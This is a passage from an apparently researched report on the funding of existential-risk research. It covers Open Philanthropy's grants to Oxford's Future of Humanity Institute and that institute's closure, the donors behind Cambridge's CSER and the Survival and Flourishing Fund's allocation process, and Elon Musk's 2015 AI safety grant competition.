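Open Philanthropy's general support in 2017 was unrestricted, but its 2018 award was for named subjects and programmes. Sandberg nonetheless describes the funding as unrestricted. The 2018 terms may not have felt restrictive to people who already wanted to do the work. Amlin had also paid for a named subject, and the researchers it funded never regarded insurance as their main business.

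The institute expanded quickly. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. A biosecurity team also formed. From 2018, the Research Scholars Programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, because earlier applicants had often seemed too attached to narrow topics. Doctoral scholarships supported Oxford students in subjects from law to zoology. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, who put desks wherever they would fit.

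The new posts affected the institute's work. Owain Evans, a specialist in AI safety, worked with two of the research scholars on a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully. Major developers still used the test in 2025, according to Ough. In March 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks for general readers. During the first wave of COVID-19 the institute's researchers set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials in several governments.

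Funding students gave Open Philanthropy a say in who would enter the field, though it did not choose individuals directly. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2020) reports that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amounts for the scholars programme and the doctoral posts in 2020 by combining its members' separate judgments.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all kinds of risk. Factory farming, for instance, makes new diseases more likely, so better protective equipment deals only with a late stage of the problem. The institute usually replied that such studies were worthwhile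 but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small group.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award provided money for AI and for biosecurity, following the division of the subject that Cremer criticises. The institute had long worked this way, but the award paid for many more people to do so.

### The largest funder's share

By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given far more than the institute's other new supporters. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grant-maker, at nearly $250,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 99% of the two funders' combined total.

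That figure is too high, because the institute was still using money it had won earlier. Open Philanthropy recorded rates of $1.23 to the pound for its 2017 grant and $1.22 for its May 2020 grant. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2021) implies a rate of $1.39 for a gift to another Oxford institute in June 2021. At these rates, Open Philanthropy's $20.4 million was worth between £14.7 million and £16.8 million, and at $1.30 it was worth about £15.7 million. If the 2015 competition grant and the European Research Council's grant are counted in the second period instead of the first, Open Philanthropy's share is about 84%. Including support from small donors and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, would lower it a little further.

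So the largest funder's share rose from at most 60% to over 80%. These shares are based on sums awarded, and the institute never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, so Open Philanthropy's share of actual spending must have been lower. Sandberg does not say how much went unspent.

The Martin School was part of Oxford and linked researchers across faculties. Its director could speak for them inside the university. Open Philanthropy gave more money, but it was based in California and had no place in Oxford's administration.

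### The freeze and the closure

The institute's relations with the Faculty of Philosophy were already poor when the largest grant arrived. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became faculty chair. Timpson declined to comment.

The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says it shocked the staff. The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation. Sandberg blames the unspent money from 2018 on these freezes and on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments.

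The institute's employment policy made a hiring freeze especially damaging. Bostrom hired people on contracts of two or three years because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Only about 30% received an offer to stay when their first contract ended. This worked well while he could replace those who left, but under a freeze the institute would shrink as contracts ended, even if nobody left early.

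The rules also hampered urgent work. Jan Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasting project, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside the university. Accepting the grant was too difficult administratively, so the project was never extended.

The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received, understandably, because a donor was asking the university to change how it ran a department. Open Philanthropy could have withheld further funding, but that would have hurt the institute more than the faculty.

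Open Philanthropy continued to give after the freeze began. In 2021 it awarded $3.1 million through the university for early-career researchers. It also gave $400,000 for administration through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates that grant to November 2021. The administration grant looks like an attempt to pay for help that the faculty could not or would not provide. If so, it didn't solve the problem. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time secondee who covered a fraction of her hours. Staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

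Dafoe's team had already left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. Late in 2022 the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent donor to longtermist causes, damaged the reputation of the institute's allies.

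In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email he had written in 1996. In it he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had written out a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

The senior staff considered several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could keep control of research and hand management to a chief executive. The institute could join an Oxford college, or leave the university as Dafoe's team had. It also held talks with the physics department about a transfer. Ough reports that staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the transfer, but he offers no evidence that they did.

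Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker. The institute closed on 16 April.

### Two accounts of the failure

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom described growing pressure to conform and then "death by bureaucracy". Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freezes and other measures were meant to throttle the institute. Bostrom argued that the faculty was used to replacing one specialist in ancient philosophy with another several decades later, while he needed to hire quickly as his research agenda changed.

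The opposing account is that the institute was uncooperative and badly managed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He was describing his own time there, which began before Open Philanthropy's grants and before Timpson became chair. Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use university email, and travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These are small offences, but a faculty responsible for someone else's staff and accounts might well find a long series of them exhausting.

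In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put too little effort into communicating with staff. He added that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. Someone later passed the letter to the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but said it had set the institute back administratively by about a year.

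Sandberg concedes part of this. He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and somewhat failed to replace its informal habits with a proper structure as it grew.

The university has said very little. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated its public statement. In it, the university says "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it decided to close the institute after such consideration. It also recognises the institute's important contribution and says researchers elsewhere at Oxford are likely to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute and that the 1996 email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted his account.

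Almost all the evidence therefore comes from the institute's side, including the evidence against the institute. This makes the charge of poor management fairly credible, since Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The charge that the faculty acted out of hostility is weaker, because the staff could see the freezes but could only guess at the motives. A small faculty short of administrators might have imposed the same measures without ill will.

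The case of the Global Priorities Institute, a similar institute in the same faculty, supports this caution. It applied philosophy and economics to how to do the most good, and it also had money from Open Philanthropy. Oxford accepted a new grant of £2.4 million for it in June 2021, during the freeze on Bostrom's institute, and it was still open when his closed. The faculty evidently did not object to the donor or to the long-term future as a subject. Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute more "academically legible", meaning that ordinary scholars could more easily understand and judge its work.

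This does not excuse how the university handled the institute's closure. If it thought the institute was unmanageable, it could have said so publicly and explained why. A freeze of more than three years deprived junior researchers of their prospects there and left a donor's money unused.

### What the money could not buy

Open Philanthropy's grants freed the institute from projects like Amlin's, supported dozens of people and gave it reserves. But the grants could not give it the power to appoint those people, and university pay scales still applied however much a donor offered. Bostrom recalled a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern and then became a junior administrator on a very low salary. The institute relied on people willing to make such sacrifices, and grants could not guarantee that it would keep finding them.

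More money also meant more work for the faculty. Each new post required a contract, a recruitment process and a manager, and the institute eventually grew larger than the faculty. Open Philanthropy may have contributed only modestly to overhead. If it already applied its present 10% cap, at most £1.2 million of the full £13.4 million would have been for overhead, or about £400,000 a year. That could still have paid for several administrators, but the donor could not make the faculty hire them, and the university's central offices may have kept part of the money.

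Freedom from academic funders had a less obvious drawback. In the early years the staff had to write papers that other scholars would recognise, partly to win grants. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". As the institute attracted money with fewer obligations, its members could ignore academic fashion, as Bostrom had always wanted, but they had less and less to show that the philosophers would value.

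A donor might have avoided some of these problems by settling the institute's legal and administrative position before paying for its expansion. Open Philanthropy made part of its 2018 award conditional on successful hiring, which protected its money if posts stayed empty. Requiring the university to provide enough administrators, or to place the institute outside a single faculty, might have helped the researchers more. Oxford could have refused, but everyone would then have known about the problem before about 40 people depended on Oxford's decision.

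Much of the work continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew after it left, and several former staff joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no link to the university. Four months after the closure, the Faculty of Philosophy announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab with entirely different staff. Bostrom's senior colleagues had hesitated to leave because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

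## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its several funders

The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. Tallinn paid its first costs. At least five other donors and foundations have supported it since, and its researchers helped win £10 million for a separate Cambridge centre on artificial intelligence. CSER never grew as fast as Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but it was still open in 2026.

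### A donor among the founders

The three founders started with a web page, reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*. They promised a prospectus for a centre in the coming months, invited offers of support, and said they hoped to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing humanity's long-term future. When they announced the centre, it had no premises or long-term funding.

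Price and Rees could not afford to fund a centre themselves. They recruited academic advisers, negotiated with the university, met funding bodies and wrote applications. Tallinn supplied the seed money and also introduced useful contacts, spoke to the press and helped to design the website, according to comments on the *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. He was a co-founder because he joined before there was a centre to fund and did some of the work.

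This put him in a different position from James Martin, who endowed a school and let Oxford choose its subjects. University rules against donor control apply once there is a gift, but a donor who helps plan a centre can affect its purpose before then. In *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, the University of Cambridge credits Tallinn's donation with setting up the centre and assures donors that its senior academics set the agenda.

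There is little sign that Tallinn pushed the academics towards a subject they would otherwise have ignored. Business Insider reported at the time that the founders named biotechnology, AI, nanotechnology, nuclear war and climate change as dangers to study. AI got most of the attention, but it was Price who made the case for it in public. He said that gorillas are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them, and that a machine more intelligent than people might treat people the same way.

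### The search for a first research grant

Soon after the announcement, Price approached the Future of Humanity Institute about joint applications. In January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year project under Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The grant would have paid for CSER's entire first research programme. If the application succeeded, the founders expected to hire a full team in spring 2014.

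*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, posted nine months after the announcement, describes how they were setting up the centre. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Bostrom's institute, became acting manager. Tallinn's gift paid Oxford for part of his time, and the institute could use that money to hire part-time staff. The gift also covered lectures, workshops, publicity, and staff time for grant-writing and fundraising.

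Two smaller donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then added to Tallinn's funding. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. Elenowitz ran an investment fund for start-ups in New York and had previously worked with Cambridge's development office. Their money paid for much the same things, including more grant-writing and fundraising.

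The European bid passed the first two rounds but was not selected in the last, although CSER reported that the reviewers ranked it highly. This gives little support to Sandberg's view that ordinary research funders avoid the subject. Most applicants to such competitions fail, and this proposal, which had four well-known leaders, got close, so the reviewers evidently did not think it was foolish. The same council later gave Bostrom's institute its 2 million euros for a project on much the same subject, ethical decisions about catastrophic threats.

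Some supporters were impatient. One reader of the 2013 update complained of "more fighting for funds than actual x-risks resistance" and noted that Bostrom had written important articles without visible funding. The reply was that outsiders underestimate the work of setting up a centre. Both were right, since nearly three years passed between the announcement and the start of CSER's first large research grant, and much of what donors gave in that time was spent on looking for more donors.

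### The Templeton and Leverhulme grants

The first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the charities founded by the investor John Templeton. It paid for a project under Price from October 2015 to September 2018. Asteroids and nuclear war were familiar threats, according to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, but new technologies, especially AI and biotechnology, might soon give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, or put that power beyond human control altogether. The researchers planned to start with a preliminary model of what was needed to study and manage such risks, test parts of it, and revise it.

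These loose terms committed the centre to technological risk but not to any one technology, and allowed for theory, practical guidelines and the recruitment of other scholars. The research ranged even more widely. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* lists a journal special issue on existential risk, a defence of a method for assessing such risks, a book, a talk on the reuse of large data sets and another on the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to disaster. The programme had returned to nuclear war, although the foundation's description had treated it as an old problem.

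A second grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for "A Science of Global Risk", dropped the emphasis on technology. The foundation calls the first project a pilot and says the second will produce academic papers, policy reports, two books and practical proposals for managing global risks such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. It argues that specialists already study climate change or nuclear war separately, but that such dangers will not arise in isolation, so someone should study them as a class.

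The centre probably changed its mind first, and the foundation followed. Applicants usually draft their own project descriptions, and the second one reads as if the centre's researchers had spent three years finding that they could not separate technology from ecology and politics. A funder that accepts such a revision gives its researchers considerable freedom.

The Leverhulme Trust made a much larger grant in December 2015, but not to CSER. It had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and researchers at CSER and CRASSH answered with a proposal for a centre on AI. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced a grant of £10 million and made clear that the new centre would stand alone, though it would work closely with CSER. (CSER and Bostrom's institute had also just won a joint grant in the 2015 competition funded by Elon Musk's gift.)

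The Leverhulme grant was for ten years (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). Price would lead the centre with Zoubin Ghahramani, and it would have branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and its parent, the Martin School, both took part (Oxford Martin School, 2015, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*). Spread evenly, the grant came to £1 million a year for four universities, which is less impressive than the total, but the funding was unusually secure.

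The Leverhulme researchers would study only AI, but they would cover it more broadly than CSER did, looking at its benefits as well as its dangers and at the near future as well as the distant one. Computer scientists and philosophers with no interest in human extinction could therefore join without embarrassment. The drawbacks for CSER were that the largest sum its people had helped to raise could not be spent on work on pandemics or climate change, and that Price now had a second centre to direct.

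### How the range of risks widened

CSER found other money for its general running costs. In March 2018, six months before the first Templeton grant ended, the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research in Cambridge, gave £668,145 over five years towards salaries at the centre. The trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) names no topic for the award, which comes to about £134,000 a year, probably enough for two or three researchers. The trust usually requires recipients to find matching money, normally from outside the university, so even a grant towards salaries could mean applying to another funder.

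By 2022 the centre's researchers were working on some dangers unrelated to new technology. They published 24 papers that year, including "Climate Endgame", on catastrophic climate scenarios, and a call to prepare for huge volcanic eruptions. They also advised governments and international bodies on pandemics, the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant. The institute's support over the previous year had let CSER pay for a director for five years, and according to the grant summary, the centre could not have recruited one otherwise. Funding a director's salary leaves the choice of research subject open. The institute has campaigned mainly about AI, yet its grant summary cites papers on volcanoes and the climate as reasons to support the centre.

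Tallinn, the centre's first donor, also co-founded the institute, so it is less independent of him than it may look. CSER listed more supporters by 2023, but some of them belonged to the same small circle.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides Tallinn's money

Tallinn later gave to many organisations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes itself as a website that organises and publishes grant recommendations, while other bodies pay the grants and set any reporting requirements. The fund does not generally keep track of what recipients do. According to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki, its donors gave about $152 million in total between 2019 and 2025, with the annual amount rising from $2 million in the first year to $35 million in the last.

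The fund's central procedure is the "S-Process", short for simulation process. It uses disagreements among experts rather than having Tallinn follow the majority.

1. An organisation applies. To be sure of consideration it must first win a small, fast grant from one of the fund's "speculators", whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen.
2. A group of recommenders, 12 of them in 2025, read the applications and discuss them.
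3. Each recommender estimates what successive amounts of money would achieve at each organisation. In a 2021 round they set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. Economists call the result a marginal utility function.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the recommenders themselves. He decides how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a further dollar.
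5. Software turns the estimates into proposed grants. In the 2021 round it let the recommenders take turns, each assigning $1,000 to whichever organisation that person thought would use it best, until the money ran out.

Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, are considering a university centre and a small charity. They score each successive $10,000 as follows.

| Amount | Ann: centre | Ann: charity | Ben: centre | Ben: charity |
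|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Second $10,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Third $10,000 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Fourth $10,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The donor has $60,000 and lets Ann and Ben each direct half, taking turns to give $10,000 at a time. Ann goes first and gives to the centre, because a first payment there is worth 10 to her and a first payment to the charity is worth 6. Ben gives to the charity. Both do the same on their second turns. On her third turn Ann gives to the charity, because a third payment to it is worth 4 to her and a third payment to the centre is worth 3. Ben then gives the charity its fourth payment, so the centre gets $20,000 in total and the charity gets $40,000.

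Now suppose the donor trusts Ann more and lets her direct $40,000, leaving Ben with $20,000. The first five payments are the same. The sixth is now Ann's, and she prefers a third payment to the centre, at 3, to a fourth for the charity, at 2. Each applicant gets $30,000. The donor has moved $10,000 from one to the other without expressing any opinion about either. (Who goes first also matters when the steps are this large. With steps of $1,000 it makes little difference.)

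Ben thinks the centre is almost worthless, but he cannot stop Ann from funding it. The fund intends this because it prefers organisations that excite at least one recommender to those that everybody finds acceptable. With only $20,000 to divide, Ann and Ben would give $10,000 to each applicant. Someone who used the average of their scores would give all $20,000 to the charity, because its second $10,000 averages 6 and the centre's first $10,000 averages 5.5. In recent rounds the fund has added an artificial recommender that uses this method, so a little of the money is now divided according to average scores.

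The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $280,000 for Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. Recommenders on the fairness track, who look for ways AI could help people with little power, accounted for $233,000, and the average recommender accounted for the other $47,000. The other two groups of recommenders offered nothing.

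The procedure also favours applicants with bigger plans, which gives them a reason to plan for more than they need. If the value of each additional dollar falls steadily from the first to the last useful one, an organisation that could use $100,000 will look half as good a use of the next dollar after receiving $50,000 as it did at the start. One that could use $200,000 will still look three-quarters as good after receiving the same amount.

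Tallinn keeps a lot of discretion. He has chosen the recommenders, with some random selection, and he publishes guidance on his priorities. In 2025 he could adjust the final amounts. He can also use what he has learned from the process to make grants it did not endorse. Delegating saves him work and exposes him to people who disagree with him, but the money is his, and nobody in the process can overrule him.

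CSER has received little from the Survival and Flourishing Fund: just over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. The rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* had distributed about $27 million by the end of 2021, so the centre's share was about 1% at most. Tallinn may have supported it by other routes, but an organisation with a donor among its founders might have expected more.

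### The centre in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's money helped CSER recruit Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, as its director. He had already run a research programme on the history and future of threats to the planet (CSER, 2023). He started in July 2023 and returned to Columbia about 18 months later as a vice dean for AI.

CSER's advertisement for Connelly's successor, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered an initial one-year term, full-time or part-time, from January 2025. The year was meant to allow time to make the case for a permanent post. The support that had paid for a five-year appointment in 2023 evidently did not guarantee another of the same length.

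S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over the centre in March 2025. She works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She has stayed beyond the initial year, and in May 2026 the University of Cambridge introduced her as the centre's new director in a report on an open course about nuclear weapons that it had helped to launch.

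CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses three Cambridge research centres. Another of the three is the Leverhulme centre, which began as a stand-alone centre. Its ten-year grant dates from 2015 and so must be at or near its end, but the institute's *People* page still listed Rachel Adams as the centre's executive director in 2026.

The staff still cover a wide range of subjects. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists a project on extreme risks and the global environment, and an assistant professor, Charlotte Hammer, whose field includes health security. Most such centres rely on research contracts. An assistant professorship is a more conventional academic post, which suggests that at least one of the centre's subjects is part of the university's ordinary structure.

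CSER's funding looks less settled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants making up most of the $34.3 million recommended that year and includes no Cambridge programme, although Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the recommenders. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, with a separate round of $2 million to $4 million for climate change. The climate round might suit CSER better than a general round in which most applicants work on AI. The fund expected to announce the climate grants by the end of November 2026.

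### Freedom or more fundraising?

CSER's researchers have had a lot of freedom to choose what they study. They moved from new technologies to biodiversity, volcanoes and nuclear weapons, and no funder seems to have objected. They could also criticise their own field. "Democratising Risk" attacks the field's dependence on a few donors, and Luke Kemp, who co-wrote it, was still on the centre's staff list in 2026.

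But this freedom came mostly from the terms of the grants, and probably not from the number of funders. The Newton Trust and the Future of Life Institute paid for salaries without prescribing a topic, and Templeton accepted a broad programme and then a broader one. The Leverhulme grant was larger than most of what CSER could hope for, but it was tied to AI. Researchers would have had less choice with five donors who each insisted on their own subject than with one donor who left the subject open.

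Having several funders also protected the centre, because when a grant ended or a donor's interests moved on, there was usually other money to pay the staff. Bostrom's institute had far more money from one source, but it closed because of a quarrel with the faculty, which more donors would probably not have settled. CSER's founders included two senior professors who had negotiated with the university from the beginning, and this may have done more for its survival than its mixture of grants.

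CSER has had to do a great deal of fundraising. Its first donors paid for this work directly, and it has never really stopped. In 2025 the centre advertised on Bright Network (2025) for a part-time assistant to the director, on a 12-month contract, whose duties would include research proposals and grant-writing. CSER's *Support us* page states that none of its work would be possible without donors.

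Funders who want recipients to be independent can add to this burden. About $9.7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, or 28%, were matching pledges, and applicants who chose this option got a better evaluation. The fund aims to give organisations more sources of support. A large charity with its own fundraisers can easily take part, but it would be much harder for a university centre with a director on a short contract and a part-time assistant.

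## Elon Musk's 10 million dollars and the research competition of 2015

CSER and Bostrom's institute depended on donors who already cared about existential risk and knew the people who studied it. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then a small Boston non-profit run almost entirely by volunteers. The institute distributed the money more openly, by inviting academics from around the world to compete for it. Musk limited how fast the institute could spend the money, but its reviewers chose the projects.

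### From a conference to a call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 on the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, paid for the whole event, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The conference led to a list of research priorities and an open letter, whose signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk cited the letter as his reason for donating, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015).

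The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million in the first round, under rules set out in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. Larger grants, of up to about $1.5 million, were for new AI policy centres.

Research had to make AI more robust or more beneficial, not just more capable. The institute gave priority to work on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time, but it accepted work on nearer problems if solving them was likely to be a first step toward that work. Reviewers had to judge the expected benefit per dollar, considering scientific merit, the chance of success and the applicant's qualifications.

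The institute wanted to pay for research that other funders would neglect. As a test of additionality, it told applicants that proposals suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American public funder of research. But it also told them that they needed no earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted people to move into the field. That made the test harder to apply, since reviewers could not easily tell whether a newcomer had changed direction or had just redescribed an old project.

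Applicants had until 1 March, about six weeks after the announcement, to send a short outline. Those who passed the first review sent a full proposal by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked the finalists.

The money reached the winners through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which a charity makes grants on someone else's advice. The institute gave the advice and followed the research, while the fund dealt with the universities' grants offices. Overhead was limited to 15%.

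### How a second funder affected the choice

Musk's money came with the awkward condition that the institute spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy. If the institute had put $500,000 of the first year's money into one-year projects and the rest into three-year projects, the three-year projects would have needed only $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving a total of $1 million unspent.

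Open Philanthropy had followed the competition closely from the start. It decided there were more good proposals than Musk's $6 million could cover, and added $1,186,000. One of its staff also helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects to meet Musk's condition.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the winning projects were below the funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy contributed. Without that money, the institute might still have funded some of them by cutting other awards.

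Open Philanthropy influenced the selection before its decision to contribute money was final. Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy believes would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. University rules against donor control did not yet apply, as was also the case when Tallinn helped plan CSER.

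The institute was both Open Philanthropy's partner and a fundraiser seeking its money, which caused some friction. Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to offer, and the institute estimated for it how many proposals were strong, based on a poll of reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

They also criticised the pressure on applicants to ask for less money. On the reviewers' advice, the institute told finalists that bids below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although the call had given that sum as the approximate minimum. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never had a chance to ask them why, but it suspects that the small sums contributed. It also suspects that the withdrawals partly explain why the winners included few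 projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

### The 37 awards

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winners from nearly 300 applications, a success rate of about 12%. Applicants had requested a total of $105 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gives the total awarded as about $7 million, while the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives it as $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the institute's annual report add up to $6.7 million.

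The table groups the projects based on their titles and compares the result with the split the institute had roughly expected. A few could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Awards | Total | Share of money | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% | 50% |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | 4 | $1.77 million | 26% | 20% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 4 | $0.46 million | 7% | 15% |
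| Education and conferences | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% | 15% |

Most of the awards were small. The median was $125,000, and 12 of the 37 were below $100,000. Another 24 ranged from $100,000 to about $343,000. The remaining award, $1.5 million for the Oxford and Cambridge centre, made up 22% of the money awarded. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many projects were meant to last three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

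The two largest project grants went to Stuart Russell of Berkeley ($342,727) and Francesca Rossi of Padua ($275,000), both members of the institute's scientific advisory board. CSER shared the largest award. Musk was an adviser to CSER, as CSER (2015) noted when he made his gift.

Russell and Rossi were prominent enough to be strong candidates in any fair competition, and a field this small had few expert judges who did not know the applicants. Open Philanthropy read the panel's written reports and concluded that it had consistently judged proposals on quality. That is useful evidence, but Open Philanthropy had its own interest in the competition because it was paying for some of the awards and had an adviser on the panel.

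### Three of the projects

The joint centre, led by Bostrom, was meant to develop policies for governments and industry before AI surpassed human abilities. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) lists the grant as £1 million. Early work included a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development and a draft by Toby Ord on the lessons of the atomic bomb. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues wrote about building learning systems that people can safely interrupt.

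Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, describes Allan Dafoe's governance programme as the main research programme to grow out of the centre. The programme published a report on China's AI strategy in 2018. At about that time Jade Leung, one of its researchers, said the team did not yet have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term. That was a modest result three years after a grant to develop policies, but the centre had helped to start a research group that continued after Bostrom's institute closed.

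The centre's award and smaller ones to Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt come to about $1.8 million, more than a quarter of the total. That matches Sandberg's figure for the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers, so his figure seems to include Cambridge's share of the centre.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how AI systems can cope with things their designers did not foresee. A program that has learned to recognise only cars, cyclists and pedestrians might confidently classify a horse as one of the three. Dietterich wanted to develop algorithms that detect unexpected events, act cautiously and ask a person for help. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the most useful of the rest. Coping with the unforeseen was a problem in ordinary computer science, but it also mattered for much more powerful AI.

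Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, received $49,310. She and her colleagues were comparing the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers, and searching the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. Grace (2015) explains in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the money, with another $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and the website. Ough writes that AI Impacts now collects experts' views on what to expect from AI and provides useful data for decision-makers.

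### Whether computer scientists moved into AI safety

The competition attracted established computer scientists. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and another winner, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, was a past president. Rossi was president of the organisation that runs the field's main international conference. By April 2017 the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

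By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about applicants who mentioned AI safety in their proposals but planned to continue work they would have done anyway. It singled out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. It judged nine others to be promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work regardless. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgments.

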